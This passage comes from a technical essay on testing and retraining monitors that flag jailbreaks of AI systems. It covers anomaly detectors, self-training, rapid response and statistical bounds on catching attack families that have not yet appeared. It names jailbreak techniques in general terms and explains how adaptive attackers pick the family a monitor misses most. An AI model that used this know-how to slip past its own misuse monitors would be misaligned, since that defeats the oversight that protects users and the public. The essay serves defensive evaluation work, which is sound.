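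Sommer and Paxson then describe why errors are especially troublesome in network security. A poor product recommendation does a shop almost no harm, while every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Network traffic also varies enormously, so harmless oddities appear all the time. Researchers have little good data for training or testing, partly because real traffic is private. When a detector finds something odd, the analyst must still work out whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson call a semantic gap.

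Most of this applies to misuse monitors. Conversations with a general assistant vary at least as much as network traffic, and privacy limits what builders can share. But an analyst can often understand a conversation by reading it, whereas a record of network packets may mean little by itself. Language-model judges narrow the semantic gap further because they can explain what seems wrong.

Sommer and Paxson advise researchers to define the threat clearly and give an anomaly detector a narrow task. Ganguly and colleagues found support for this when they treated maths problems as normal and topics such as philosophy and cooking as anomalies. Nearly every method worked, including those that had failed on harmful prompts. An anomaly detector may therefore suit a maths tutor or a customer-service assistant better than a general chatbot, although it will mostly find users who are off topic.

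### Sharing the false-alarm budget

Builders can run a supervised classifier and an anomaly detector together, raising an alarm if either flags an input. If their false-positive rates are *α*₁ and *α*₂, the combined rate is at most *α*₁ + *α*₂. To stay within a total of 1%, the classifier has to give up part of its budget and will catch fewer attacks by itself. If it catches a share *d*₁ at its new threshold, and the anomaly detector catches a share *e* of the attacks it misses, the combined detection rate is:

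*d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁)*e*

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the copies for families G and H caught 52% and 30% of attacks. If each copy gave half its false-positive budget to an anomaly detector, the copy's threshold would have to rise to between 0.90 and 0.95. If scores are spread evenly within that range, the copies alone would then catch about 24% of G and 27% of H.

To make up the loss, the anomaly detector would have to catch 37% of the attacks the classifier now misses in G, but only 4% in H. G is a threshold failure, so the classifier catches many more attacks when it is allowed more false alarms. H is a ranking failure, so the same allowance helps the classifier little and might help the anomaly detector more. Builders can't know in advance which kind of family will come next, but they can measure *e* on each left-out family and compare different splits.

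Combining signals doesn't always help. When Ganguly and colleagues added a language model's safety analysis to each prompt before T3 computed the embeddings, AUROC on OR-Bench fell from 0.934 to 0.858, apparently because the analysis made borderline safe prompts look more like harmful ones.

Another option is to let the classifier keep the whole budget for blocking and use the anomaly detector only to choose conversations for review. A false alarm then takes some review time instead of interrupting a user, so the detector can be less precise. But review may come too late to stop the first few attacks. Builders can also set the number of alarms directly. If reviewers have time for 500 of the 10 million conversations, the detector can send them the 500 most anomalous.

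A judge model can review the anomaly detector's flags first. Suppose the detector flags 50 of the 100 attacks and 100,000 harmless conversations, and the judge has the detection and false alarm rates that BELLS reports for GPT-4. If the two make independent errors, the judge passes on about 43 attacks and 1,500 harmless conversations, or 35 false alarms for each attack instead of 2,000. The real figure would probably be worse, because both are more likely to misclassify a harmless conversation if it is strange. Ganguly and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which T3 screens for clear outliers and a slower reasoning model handles cases near the boundary.

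When a reviewer confirms that an anomaly is an attack, the staff can search recent traffic for its nearest neighbours. Some may be attacks that used the same technique but scored too low for review, and the builders can use these as their first labelled examples of a new family.

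## Retraining as new attacks appear

Builders can retrain a monitor once they have labelled examples of a new kind of attack, and this happens repeatedly while the monitor is in service. Testing by leaving out one attack family at a time doesn't reproduce this process well. A test copy trained without family C still trains on families D to H, even if attackers invented those later and borrowed from C. If the test splits the data by date instead, the copy trains only on what the builders would have known at the time.

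### The test by date

1. Choose a cut-off date. Train the monitor and set its threshold using only attacks and harmless inputs from before that date.
2. Test the monitor on everything from the next period, such as a month.
3. Add that month to the training data, move the cut-off forward, retrain and repeat.

Running a monitor that never retrains on the same months shows how much the retraining helps.

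Testing a monitor on data from after its training period captures changes that leaving out an attack family does not. Harmless traffic changes as people find new uses for AI systems, and old attacks become more or less common. Testing by date can also measure how much delay hurts the monitor's performance. If labelling takes six weeks, the builders can leave a six-week gap between the training data and the test data.

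A monthly average catch rate can hide poor detection of a new attack family. Suppose a monitor has trained only on families A to G, and a new family, H, accounts for 5% of the next month's attacks. If the monitor catches 95.6% of attacks from A to G and 30% of those from H, it catches 92.3% of the month's attacks overall. Builders should therefore report a separate catch rate for families that first appeared after the training cut-off.

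The test also replays a single history, in which each attack family is new only once, so the test may contain very few new families. The attackers in that history were trying to beat other systems, not this monitor.

### Earlier tests on intrusions and malware

The KDD Cup 1999, a contest to detect network intrusions, was an early test on unfamiliar attacks. According to UCI, the university that hosts the data, the organisers used seven weeks of simulated military network traffic for training and two weeks for testing. The training data held 24 types of attack, and the test data added 14 more. UCI also reports that some experts believe most novel attacks are variants of known ones. Dabas and colleagues later made a similar argument about jailbreaks.

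The data had serious flaws. FKIE-CAD's *KDD Cup 1999*, a guide to the dataset, notes that it has many duplicate records and that denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, make up 71% of the test set. A good overall score could therefore hide failures on the 14 new types.

Dates became central in research on malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, retested published malware classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They set three rules:

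- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test must match its real share, which they put at about 10%.

If the malicious and harmless apps in a test come from different periods, a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones. Similarly, a misuse monitor tested on jailbreaks from 2023 and harmless conversations from 2026 could score well by telling old conversations from new ones.

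They measured performance with the F1 score, which counts both missed malware and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + misses)

In cross-validation, the malware classifiers DREBIN and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. They scored 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. Cross-validation had put examples of nearly every malware family in the training data, including families that nobody would have known about at the time.

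To summarise a classifier's decline in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues take the area under its monthly scores. If *f(k)* is the score in month *k* and there are *N* months:

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × the sum of (*f(k)* + *f(k+1)*) / 2 for *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

The table shows how retraining changed the AUT (area under time) of the F1 score over 24 months. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, for example, would give an AUT of 0.7.

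| Apps labelled for monthly retraining | Total labelled | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| The 1% with the most uncertain scores | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| The 10% with the most uncertain scores | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling the most uncertain tenth of the apps gave more than 90% of the benefit of labelling them all. But even with every app labelled, neither classifier got back to its cross-validation score. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), concludes that retrained classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time.

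### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests on jailbreaks organised by date. Its data runs from February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from a public collection, which the team relabelled by hand because many prompts labelled as jailbreaks were ordinary role-play or lacked a harmful request.

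The other 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The team used archived copies of the site to estimate each jailbreak's popularity over time, then sampled ten jailbreaks a day. Half the time they imitated novices, who choose the jailbreaks with the most votes, and half the time they imitated experienced users, who choose those gaining votes fastest. They combined each jailbreak with a different harmful request.

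Their monitor is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They first trained it on one month of human-labelled data. Each week after that, the monitor labelled the new prompts, and they added these to its training data as if the labels were correct and retrained it, a method called self-training. The table compares this monitor with one that was never retrained and one that was retrained each week on human labels.

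| Monitor | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the share of missed attacks from 4.2% to 0.3%, with no human labels after the first month. In the last month of the data, the monitor that never retrained caught 94.5% of attacks, and the self-trained one still caught 99.7%. Monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining that month.

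These results are strong evidence that self-training can keep up with gradual change, but the test contains less novelty than its length suggests. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website use only 74 distinct prompts, so each prompt appears about 40 times on average with different requests. Piet and colleagues also limited the data to reusable, human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message, and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the monitor. Llama-3.2 dates from 2024, so it may have already learned about popular jailbreaks from 2023 when the simulation began. That would make even the monitor that never retrained look better than a real one from early 2023.

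### How self-training can reinforce its own misses

Self-training works when each week's attacks resemble the previous week's closely enough for the monitor to label most of them correctly. Training on those labels then prepares the monitor for slightly different attacks the following week.

A sudden change can have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 attacks from family H arrive in one week, and the invented monitor has trained only on A to G. It flags 30 and labels the other 70 harmless. If the attacks all look alike to the monitor, retraining on these labels trains it to give such inputs a 30% chance of being attacks. If its scores work as probabilities and its threshold is 0.90, it would then stop flagging even the 30 it used to catch. Self-training is most reliable for families the monitor already detects well. Family A would not cause this problem, because the monitor would label 96 of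 its 100 attacks correctly.

Piet and colleagues found several set-ups in which self-training did worse than no retraining. The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main experiment | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial human labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
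| Retraining on only the most uncertain 10% of prompts | 98.0% | 96.8% | Not tested |
| Training only a small classifier on top of a frozen language model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The team ran each variation only once, and the result for the monitor that never retrained is uncertain by about two points, so some of these losses could be due to chance. Human labels still worked well wherever the team tried them, which suggests that the monitor's own labels caused the problem. In the malware study, uncertain examples gave the most benefit per label because people labelled them, but these are the examples a monitor is most likely to get wrong when it does the labelling itself.

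The self-trained monitor caught only 9% of AutoDAN attacks and 12% of GCG attacks. Both are automated attacks that were absent from the data. If the monitor had then trained on its own labels for these attacks, about nine in ten would have entered the training data as harmless.

One remedy is to get labels from a check that makes different mistakes. The same team built a second detector that looks at what a jailbreak does:

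1. It selects prompts whose answers a moderation tool flags as harmful.
2. A language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful request.
3. The detector combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a test model.
4. It raises an alarm if the answers contain at least five types of harm.

This detector caught 40% of the AutoDAN attacks and 59% of the GCG attacks. On the main data, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Piet and colleagues think this false-positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining, so they suggest using the detector to find cases for human analysts.

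### Adapting from one observed attack

After an analyst confirms a new attack, the monitor's builders may have only one example of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to adapt a monitor using that single example. The paper argues that developers who can't stop every jailbreak in advance should try to find new ones quickly and block the whole class each one belongs to.

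The main technique is to generate more examples from an observed jailbreak. A language model receives the jailbreak and a different harmful request, summarises the jailbreak's strategy, and writes a new prompt that applies it to the new request. Repeating this for many requests produces training examples that share a strategy but ask for different things. The team made 1,000 attempts for each strategy and added an equal number of harmless prompts to the complete set.

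They tested five ways of using these examples against six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers and gradual escalation. They also tested variants that the defence had not seen, such as a Morse code attack when the observed cipher attacks used shifted letters or number codes.

Fine-tuning the monitor on the generated examples worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks that used the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants. The team reset the threshold to keep the overall refusal rate at its pre-training level, so the improvement didn't come simply from blocking more prompts. Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly, probably partly because the fine-tuning data included other WildChat prompts.

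Generating many examples greatly reduced the attacks' success rate. Averaged over both kinds of test, the rate was 12% when the team trained on repeated copies of the observed attacks and about 1.3% with 1,000 generation attempts per strategy. Using a more capable language model to write the examples helped less.

Some generated prompts failed to reproduce the original strategy, including one based on a cipher. Similarly, Ming and colleagues report that the one threat Sangfor's system couldn't handle used a language with little available text, and the models that generate its training data are weak in that language. Builders therefore need to check generated examples before training on them, especially for unusual encodings and languages.

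Rapid response also depends on noticing the attack in time. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out. If the monitor catches 30% of family H and the attacks are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first ten attacks raises an alarm, but a reviewer still has to find that alarm among the false ones. They acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm. It suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer has time to respond.

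### Automatic updates

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updates its monitor automatically when a prompt looks anomalous. The monitor is based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the average safe prompt and the average plainly unsafe prompt in its training data. If the prompt is far from both, the monitor treats it as a possible new attack and updates itself.

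The anomaly detector found 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. That implies about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts in the test, or 3.5%. The training data may have made the task easier. The ordinary prompts in it were all under 100 characters, so jailbreaks could stand out by their length. The team had also trained the detector on 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection, which may have included some of the same techniques.

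The monitor then needed a median of only two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best detection rate on a new type of attack. These updates used only jailbreaks that the anomaly detector had correctly identified. In deployment, the detector would also flag some harmless prompts, and training the monitor on them as attacks would teach it to block them.

Updating on new data can also make a model worse at what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. After the updates, the monitor had a median F1 score of 85% on the 954 ordinary prompts, compared with 80% when they retrained all the parameters. Both versions caught nearly every new jailbreak.

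The results for full retraining are hard to distinguish from those of a monitor that flags everything. Of the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 were plainly unsafe requests. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the ones to detect, a monitor that flagged everything would score 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314), or 80.3%, on these prompts. It would also catch every jailbreak. LoRA did better, but the test included no harmless prompts in the form of the new attacks.

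Yang and colleagues also updated one monitor on all ten attack types, one after another, and it caught every test attack of each type. But they tested it on each type immediately after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor still caught the first type after learning the tenth.

Ming and colleagues later tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past Sangfor's monitor. On two new kinds of misinformation, the anomaly detector flagged nothing because the requests looked ordinary, so the monitor never adapted. On the other four threats, it flagged only 20–60% of the examples.

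Some systems adapt without retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks. When the prompt check misses an attack but a separate check on the response catches it, the system adds the prompt to the library. When the library started empty, detection rose from 3.3% to 80% after an average of 90 attacks.

An attack stays in a library unless someone deletes it, but the library can produce more false alarms as it grows. This system bases its similarity score on the three closest entries. If the score is their average similarity, a new entry can raise a harmless prompt's score but never lower it. The feedback also fails when both checks miss the same attack, because that attack isn't added to the library.

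### Keeping detection of older threats

Sangfor's system reduces forgetting by training each new version from the original base model on all the data it has kept. This takes more compute than a small update, but a failed attempt doesn't affect the next version. Ming and colleagues tested every version on six new threats, including those it hadn't yet been trained on. The table gives the F1 scores.

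| Threat, in order of training | Last version before training on it | First version after | Final version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Misinformation about territory | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Mathematical symbols | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

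The monitor's score on each threat fell by no more than about half a point between that threat's first update and the final version. Scores on six general safety benchmarks stayed roughly level, though one fell by four points in a single update before recovering. Training on other threats helped a little with new ones. The score on the mathematical symbols technique rose from 58.0% to 68.7% over five updates before the monitor had trained on it.

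The scores before training come from real threats, but they probably understate how well the monitor handles new threats in general. Sangfor updated the monitor only for threats that had got past it, so a new technique it already caught would not appear in the table.

The role-play update also reduced false alarms. The original monitor caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. Training on data that included harmless role-play cut the false-positive rate to 1.7% and left detection about the same.

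### What to do when a new family appears

When a new family appears, the builders can follow these steps, testing the old monitor before they retrain it.

1. Have a person confirm the attack and collect examples. Ming and colleagues require at least 30, and they keep the human check so that attackers can't easily poison the training data.
2. Run the released monitor on the new family at its existing threshold and record the detection rate.
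3. Set aside some requests for testing. Generate attacks from the rest, along with harmless prompts in the same form.
4. Retrain on the new examples and all the older data.
5. Reset the threshold on recent harmless inputs that the monitor didn't train on.
6. Test the new version on every older family, on fresh attacks from the new family, and on harmless inputs from each source.
7. Release it if it passes limits set in advance. Otherwise, keep the old version in service and try again.

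The examples in step 2 shouldn't come only from alarms, because the old monitor caught all of those and would look better than it is. Examples found only because the monitor missed them would bias the result the other way. The builders can avoid both problems by applying the new technique to a fresh set of requests and testing the old monitor on all of them.

Step 6 is necessary because adding one family can reduce detection of others, as happened with MTK. Sangfor's release rule requires an F1 score of at least 95% on the new threat and a drop of no more than five points on any earlier threat. If the score on the new threat is below 90%, the system generates new training data. For other failures, it gives the monitor another round of training focused on its errors.

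Checking a five-point limit requires a careful comparison when the test sets are small. Suppose H is the new family, and the hypothetical monitor's true detection rates for A to G haven't changed. If the builders test the old and new versions on separate samples of 100 attacks from each older family, there is about a one-in-five chance that detection appears to fall by more than five points for at least one family. Running both versions on the same attacks removes much of this noise and shows which attacks the new version has started to miss. The builders should also add some new attacks each time, because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use.

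## Estimating detection of attacks not yet invented

New attack techniques will reach the monitor before anyone has collected examples of them, however often the builders retrain it. The released version of the hypothetical monitor catches 94.9% of fresh attacks from the eight families it trained on, while the test copies caught 75.6% of attacks from families left out of their training. To forecast detection of the next family from the 75.6% figure, the builders must assume something about how that family relates to the first eight.

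### When past families are a fair sample

The usual assumption is that attack families are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally probable. The next family then has no special position. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines exchangeability for grouped data as meaning that all the probabilities stay the same if the groups are reordered, or if the observations within a group are. Its example is a study that samples classrooms, then children within each classroom, and has to predict the test score of a child in a new classroom. Children in the same classroom tend to resemble each other, as attacks in the same family do, so the researchers can't treat all the children as exchangeable regardless of classroom.

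Exchangeable families can still have very different detection rates, such as 96% for family A and 30% for family H, but the rates can't follow a trend, such as attacks getting harder to detect every year. Builders can look for a trend in a test by date. Suppose G and H, the hardest of the eight families to detect, are also the two newest. If the families were exchangeable, the chance of that would be 1 in 28, so the builders would have some reason to doubt the assumption. With only eight families, they could easily miss a weaker trend.

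The assumption can also fail because of how builders collect attacks. They mostly learn about techniques that someone published or a monitor detected, but an attacker may keep the next technique private.

### Where the next family will rank

If nine families are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the hardest to detect. The chance that the next family scores below H, the worst of the first eight at 30%, is therefore at most 1 in 9, or 11%. More generally, with *K* past families:

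Pr(next family scores below the *j*-th lowest past rate) ≤ *j* / (*K* + 1)

The next family has at most a 2 in 9 chance of scoring below G's 52% and at most a 3 in 9 chance of scoring below F's 71%. These bounds hold however detection rates are distributed, but they apply to measured rates, so the builders should measure the next family on 100 attacks too.

To lower the 11% to 5%, the builders need 19 families, because 1/(19 + 1) is 5%. More attacks from the same eight families wouldn't help. The eleven extra families would probably also lower the worst rate, since the chance that at least one of them scores below 30% is 11 in 19. The guarantee would then be firmer, but for a lower detection rate.

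The bound is also an average over all the sets of eight families that the builders might have collected. If they happened to collect eight easy ones, the chance that the next family scores below the worst of the eight is higher than 1 in 9, and they can't know this.

### A range for the next family

The rank bound covers only the chance of a bad result. For a range, the builders need to assume a shape for the distribution of detection rates. A common choice is a bell curve on the log-odds scale, where a detection rate *d* becomes:

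*y* = ln(*d* / (1 − *d*))

The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a range calculated on it always converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. The same calculation on the raw percentages would put the upper end of the range for the next family at 134%. (A family with a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, and statisticians usually get round this by adding half an attack to each count.)

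The eight families have a mean log-odds *ȳ* of 1.48 and a standard deviation *s* of 1.35. The 95% intervals are:

typical family: *ȳ* ± *t* *s* / √*K*

next family: *ȳ* ± *t* *s* √(1 + 1/*K*)

For eight families *t* is 2.36, a value from Student's t-distribution that allows for having estimated *s* from so few families.

| What the builders want to know | Interval, log-odds | Interval, detection rate |
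|---|---:|---:|
| The rate for a typical family | 0.35 to 2.61 | 59% to 93% |
| The rate for the next single family | −1.91 to 4.88 | 13% to 99% |

The interval from 59% to 93% estimates the middle of the distribution across attack families, so it is the wrong forecast for the next family. It narrows as builders add families, but the interval for a single new family narrows much less, because families differ however many the builders have tested. With an unlimited number of families and the same spread between them, the interval for a new family would still run from about 24% to 98%.

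Eight families are too few to check whether scores follow a bell curve. If they do, the next family has about a 7% chance of scoring below 30%. That is lower than the rank bound of 11%, but the difference depends entirely on the assumed shape. If some techniques defeat the monitor completely and their scores cluster near 0%, the curve could badly understate the risk.

### How often a new family turns up

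New families do less damage if they are rare. Suppose the operator's log holds 400 confirmed incidents, 388 of them from the eight families. The other 12 each used a different technique that appears only once in the log. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next incident in the log will belong to a new family:

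chance of a new family ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *f*₁ is the number of families that appear exactly once and *n* is the number of incidents, so the estimate is 12/400, or 3%.

The reasoning resembles a leave-one-out test. When one incident is removed from the log, the other 399 lack its family only if that family appears once, which is true for 12 of the 400 incidents. If the incidents are exchangeable, the next one is about as likely to belong to a new family as one removed at random, which is about 3%. Because 12 is a small count, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 5.2%.

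The estimate also depends on how the operator counts incidents. If 200 of the 400 incidents were copies of one script from an online forum and the operator counted the script once, the estimate would be 12 in 201, or 6%. Both figures are valid. The 3% is the estimated chance that the next attack, copies included, belongs to a new family, while the 6% is the estimated chance that the next independently written attack does. Dividing families more finely also tends to raise the estimate, because it creates more families with a single incident.

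### The expected miss rate

The builders can now combine the two kinds of attack. If *u* is the share of attacks from new families, the expected share of attacks that the monitor misses is:

(1 − *u*) × (miss rate for known families) + *u* × (miss rate for new families)

With the figures for the invented monitor, this is 0.97 × 5.1% + 0.03 × 24.4%, or about 5.7%. The calculation assumes that known attacks are spread evenly over the families. It also counts the 12 one-off techniques as known, which is reasonable only if the builders have generated training examples from each.

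New families account for only about an eighth of these expected misses. A builder who trusted this figure would conclude that improving detection of known families matters more than preparing for new ones.

However, the log contains only attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose the monitor is the only way attacks get into it. A new family that the monitor often misses then makes up a smaller share of the log than of real attacks. To correct for this, the builders can multiply the odds in the log by the ratio of the two detection rates:

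*u* / (1 − *u*) = (0.03 / 0.97) × (detection of known families / detection of new families)

The table shows what the same log would mean at four detection rates for new families.

| Detection of new families | Real share of attacks from new families | Real overall miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 75.6% | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 22.7% | 24.4% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 75.1% |

The correction is tiny if new families behave like the average left-out family, but a log in which 3% of incidents are new is equally consistent with a monitor that misses three quarters of all attacks. Even a very long log can't rule out a family that the monitor never flags, because such a family adds nothing to the log. The left-out tests are some evidence against the bottom two rows, since no family scored below 30%, but the interval for the next family goes down to 13%.

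The builders therefore need incidents from sources other than the monitor, such as user reports, bounty programmes and later searches of stored traffic. If a separate search finds 40 attacks and the monitor had flagged 30 of them, the monitor catches roughly three quarters of the attacks such a search can find. This estimate is too high if the search and the monitor tend to miss the same attacks. Reading random conversations would avoid that problem but takes far too long. With 100 attacks in 10 million conversations and a miss rate of 5.7%, reviewers would need to read about 1.75 million conversations for each missed attack they found.

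### Why leave-one-out results only approximate the guarantee

Even if families are exchangeable, the 1-in-9 bound isn't quite exact for the released monitor, which was trained on one more family than each test copy. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) gives the same reason that ordinary leave-one-out prediction has no guarantee that holds for all data.

The jackknife predicts a number with the full model and uses leave-one-out errors to set a margin around the prediction. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) construct a case in which a jackknife interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time never contains it. The case is contrived because its models always get less accurate when they train on one more observation, so the leave-one-out errors understate the full model's error. But extra data can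 hurt real monitors too, as the tests on hidden instructions in *When Benchmarks Lie* showed.

Their remedy, the jackknife+, also uses the leave-one-out models to make the new prediction. An interval with a 90% target then contains the true value at least 80% of the time, whatever the data or training method, and usually close to 90% in practice. A more cautious version guarantees the full 90% but tends to give intervals too wide to be useful.

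The same idea gives an exact result for eight known attack families and the next one to appear. Any two of these nine families can be compared fairly by their detection rates under a copy of the monitor trained on the other seven, because both are new to that copy. At most one family can have the lower rate in all eight of its comparisons, since two such families would each have to score below the other. If the nine families are exchangeable, the next family is that one with probability at most 1 in 9. So with probability at least 8 in 9, at least one of the eight test copies, each trained without one known family, will do at least as well on the next family as on the family it left out.

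This result for the copies carries over to the release only if training on one more family changes little, a property statisticians call stability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that with a stable training method, a slightly widened jackknife interval contains the true value nearly as often as intended. The builders can check stability by training copies that leave out two families at a time. If detection of H stays near 30% whichever other family is also missing, adding an eighth family will probably not change detection of the next new family much.

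#### An exact guarantee at a price

Builders can avoid the approximation by never training on the families they use to set the threshold. Lee and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach, which they call hierarchical conformal prediction. Applied to a misuse monitor, it would work like this:

1. Train the monitor on some families and keep eight others for calibration, with 100 attacks from each.
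2. Give each of the 800 calibration attacks a weight of 1/900. Give the remaining ninth of the weight to an imaginary attack that no threshold catches.
3. Lower the threshold until the flagged attacks carry the desired share of the weight. For 80%, the monitor has to flag 720 of the 800.

A single attack from the next family will then have at least an 80% chance of raising an alarm. The method does not limit false alarms. In the left-out test, the copies caught only 605 of 800 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a threshold that catches 720 would probably flag many more harmless inputs.

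The imaginary attack limits the detection rate the builders can guarantee. With eight calibration families, they can't guarantee more than 8/9, or 89%, unless the monitor flags everything. To guarantee 95%, they need 19 calibration families, the same number as for the 5% rank bound. If they have only eight families in total and train on four, the four left for calibration limit the guarantee to 80%.

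The guarantee also applies to a single attack from the next family, not to that family's detection rate. A monitor that caught every attack from four out of five families and none from the fifth would satisfy an 80% guarantee. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to cases where a few observations from the new group are already available, such as when reviewers have confirmed the first attacks from a new family.

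### When attackers choose the family

The estimates so far concern one new family that arrives by chance, but attackers can try several. If ten new families appear and all 18 are exchangeable, the hardest of the 18 is one of the new ones with probability 10 in 18, or 56%. In general, the chance that at least one of *m* new families scores below the old worst is:

*m* / (*K* + *m*)

With 72 new families, it reaches 90%.

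An attacker who can compare the ten will use the one the monitor detects least often, and others may copy it. The expected miss rate may then be too low, because it assumes that new families stay as rare as they were in the log. If half of all attacks moved to a family the monitor catches 30% of the time, the overall miss rate would rise from 5.7% to about 38% until the builders retrained the monitor.

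An attacker who compares families risks an account ban, because each failed attempt can raise an alarm. The attacker also needs a technique that gets a useful answer from the model, and the one that best evades the monitor may not get one. The 56% is therefore the chance that a harder family exists among the ten, which is higher than the chance that an attacker finds and can use it.

Exchangeability fails completely when attackers design a technique to beat this particular monitor. Attackers who adapt to a defence often beat it even if it did well on fixed tests, and *When Benchmarks Lie* cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. No calculation from past families can bound the detection rate for such an attack, because it is not drawn from the same source as they were.

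In November 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a case study on how the method of selecting attacks can make tests of monitors misleading.

### Measuring the effort to find an attack

Builders can measure how long skilled people need to find an attack that works, rather than what share of attacks the monitor catches. This lets testers adapt to the monitor and doesn't require anyone to sort attacks into families. It also shows progress that a yes-or-no result would hide. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that AISI found some way around every system it tested, but its testers needed longer than before to find a universal jailbreak.

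Suppose successes occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the rate, with 95% confidence:

*λ* ≤ 3.0 / *T*

In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's 2026 system, nobody found a universal jailbreak. The upper bound on the rate of finding one is therefore about 0.18 per 100 hours, or one every 570 hours. But testers found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight target questions in enough detail. Counting that as a success raises the bound to about 0.28 per 100 hours. Because the bound depends on what counts as a success, builders should decide this before the test starts.

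Even the lower bound implies only weak protection against many attackers. At a rate of 0.18 universal jailbreaks per 100 hours, another 1,000 hours of searching would have about an 83% chance of producing at least one. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,700 hours without a success aren't enough to show that.

The calculation also assumes that every hour of testing had the same chance of success. If only 5% of the hours came from experts and the other testers had no realistic chance of success, the experts' 85 hours would support a bound of 3.5 per 100 expert hours, which is 20 times weaker. This is a real concern because experts outside the bounty programme broke an earlier version that the programme's participants had not fully broken.

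One person's long search may also find attacks that many short searches miss. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, and the only universal jailbreak of an earlier design took 100. If most testers give up after ten hours, a large total number of testing hours is weak evidence about attacks that take one person 100 hours to develop. The team estimated the total from logs of requests to the model, so it probably leaves out much of the time testers spent thinking or preparing elsewhere.

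Money is another way to measure effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compares what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Testers got this help from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not get it from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test conditions were identical, the comparison between models is fairer than one between separate bounty programmes. For the two models that resisted, the result gives only a minimum cost, and only for the methods the testers tried.

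Testers may also put in less effort than a determined attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes compensating for this by giving them advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds that make the system easier to attack. It also recommends separating the testers from the people who build the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots. These measures make the test harder to pass, but nobody knows how many hours of a real attacker's extra effort they make up for.

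### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance treats forecasts of this kind as one part of a larger case. In its February 2025 principles, the AI Security Institute recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably including which attackers they should stop.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop harmful behaviour, some keep attackers from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
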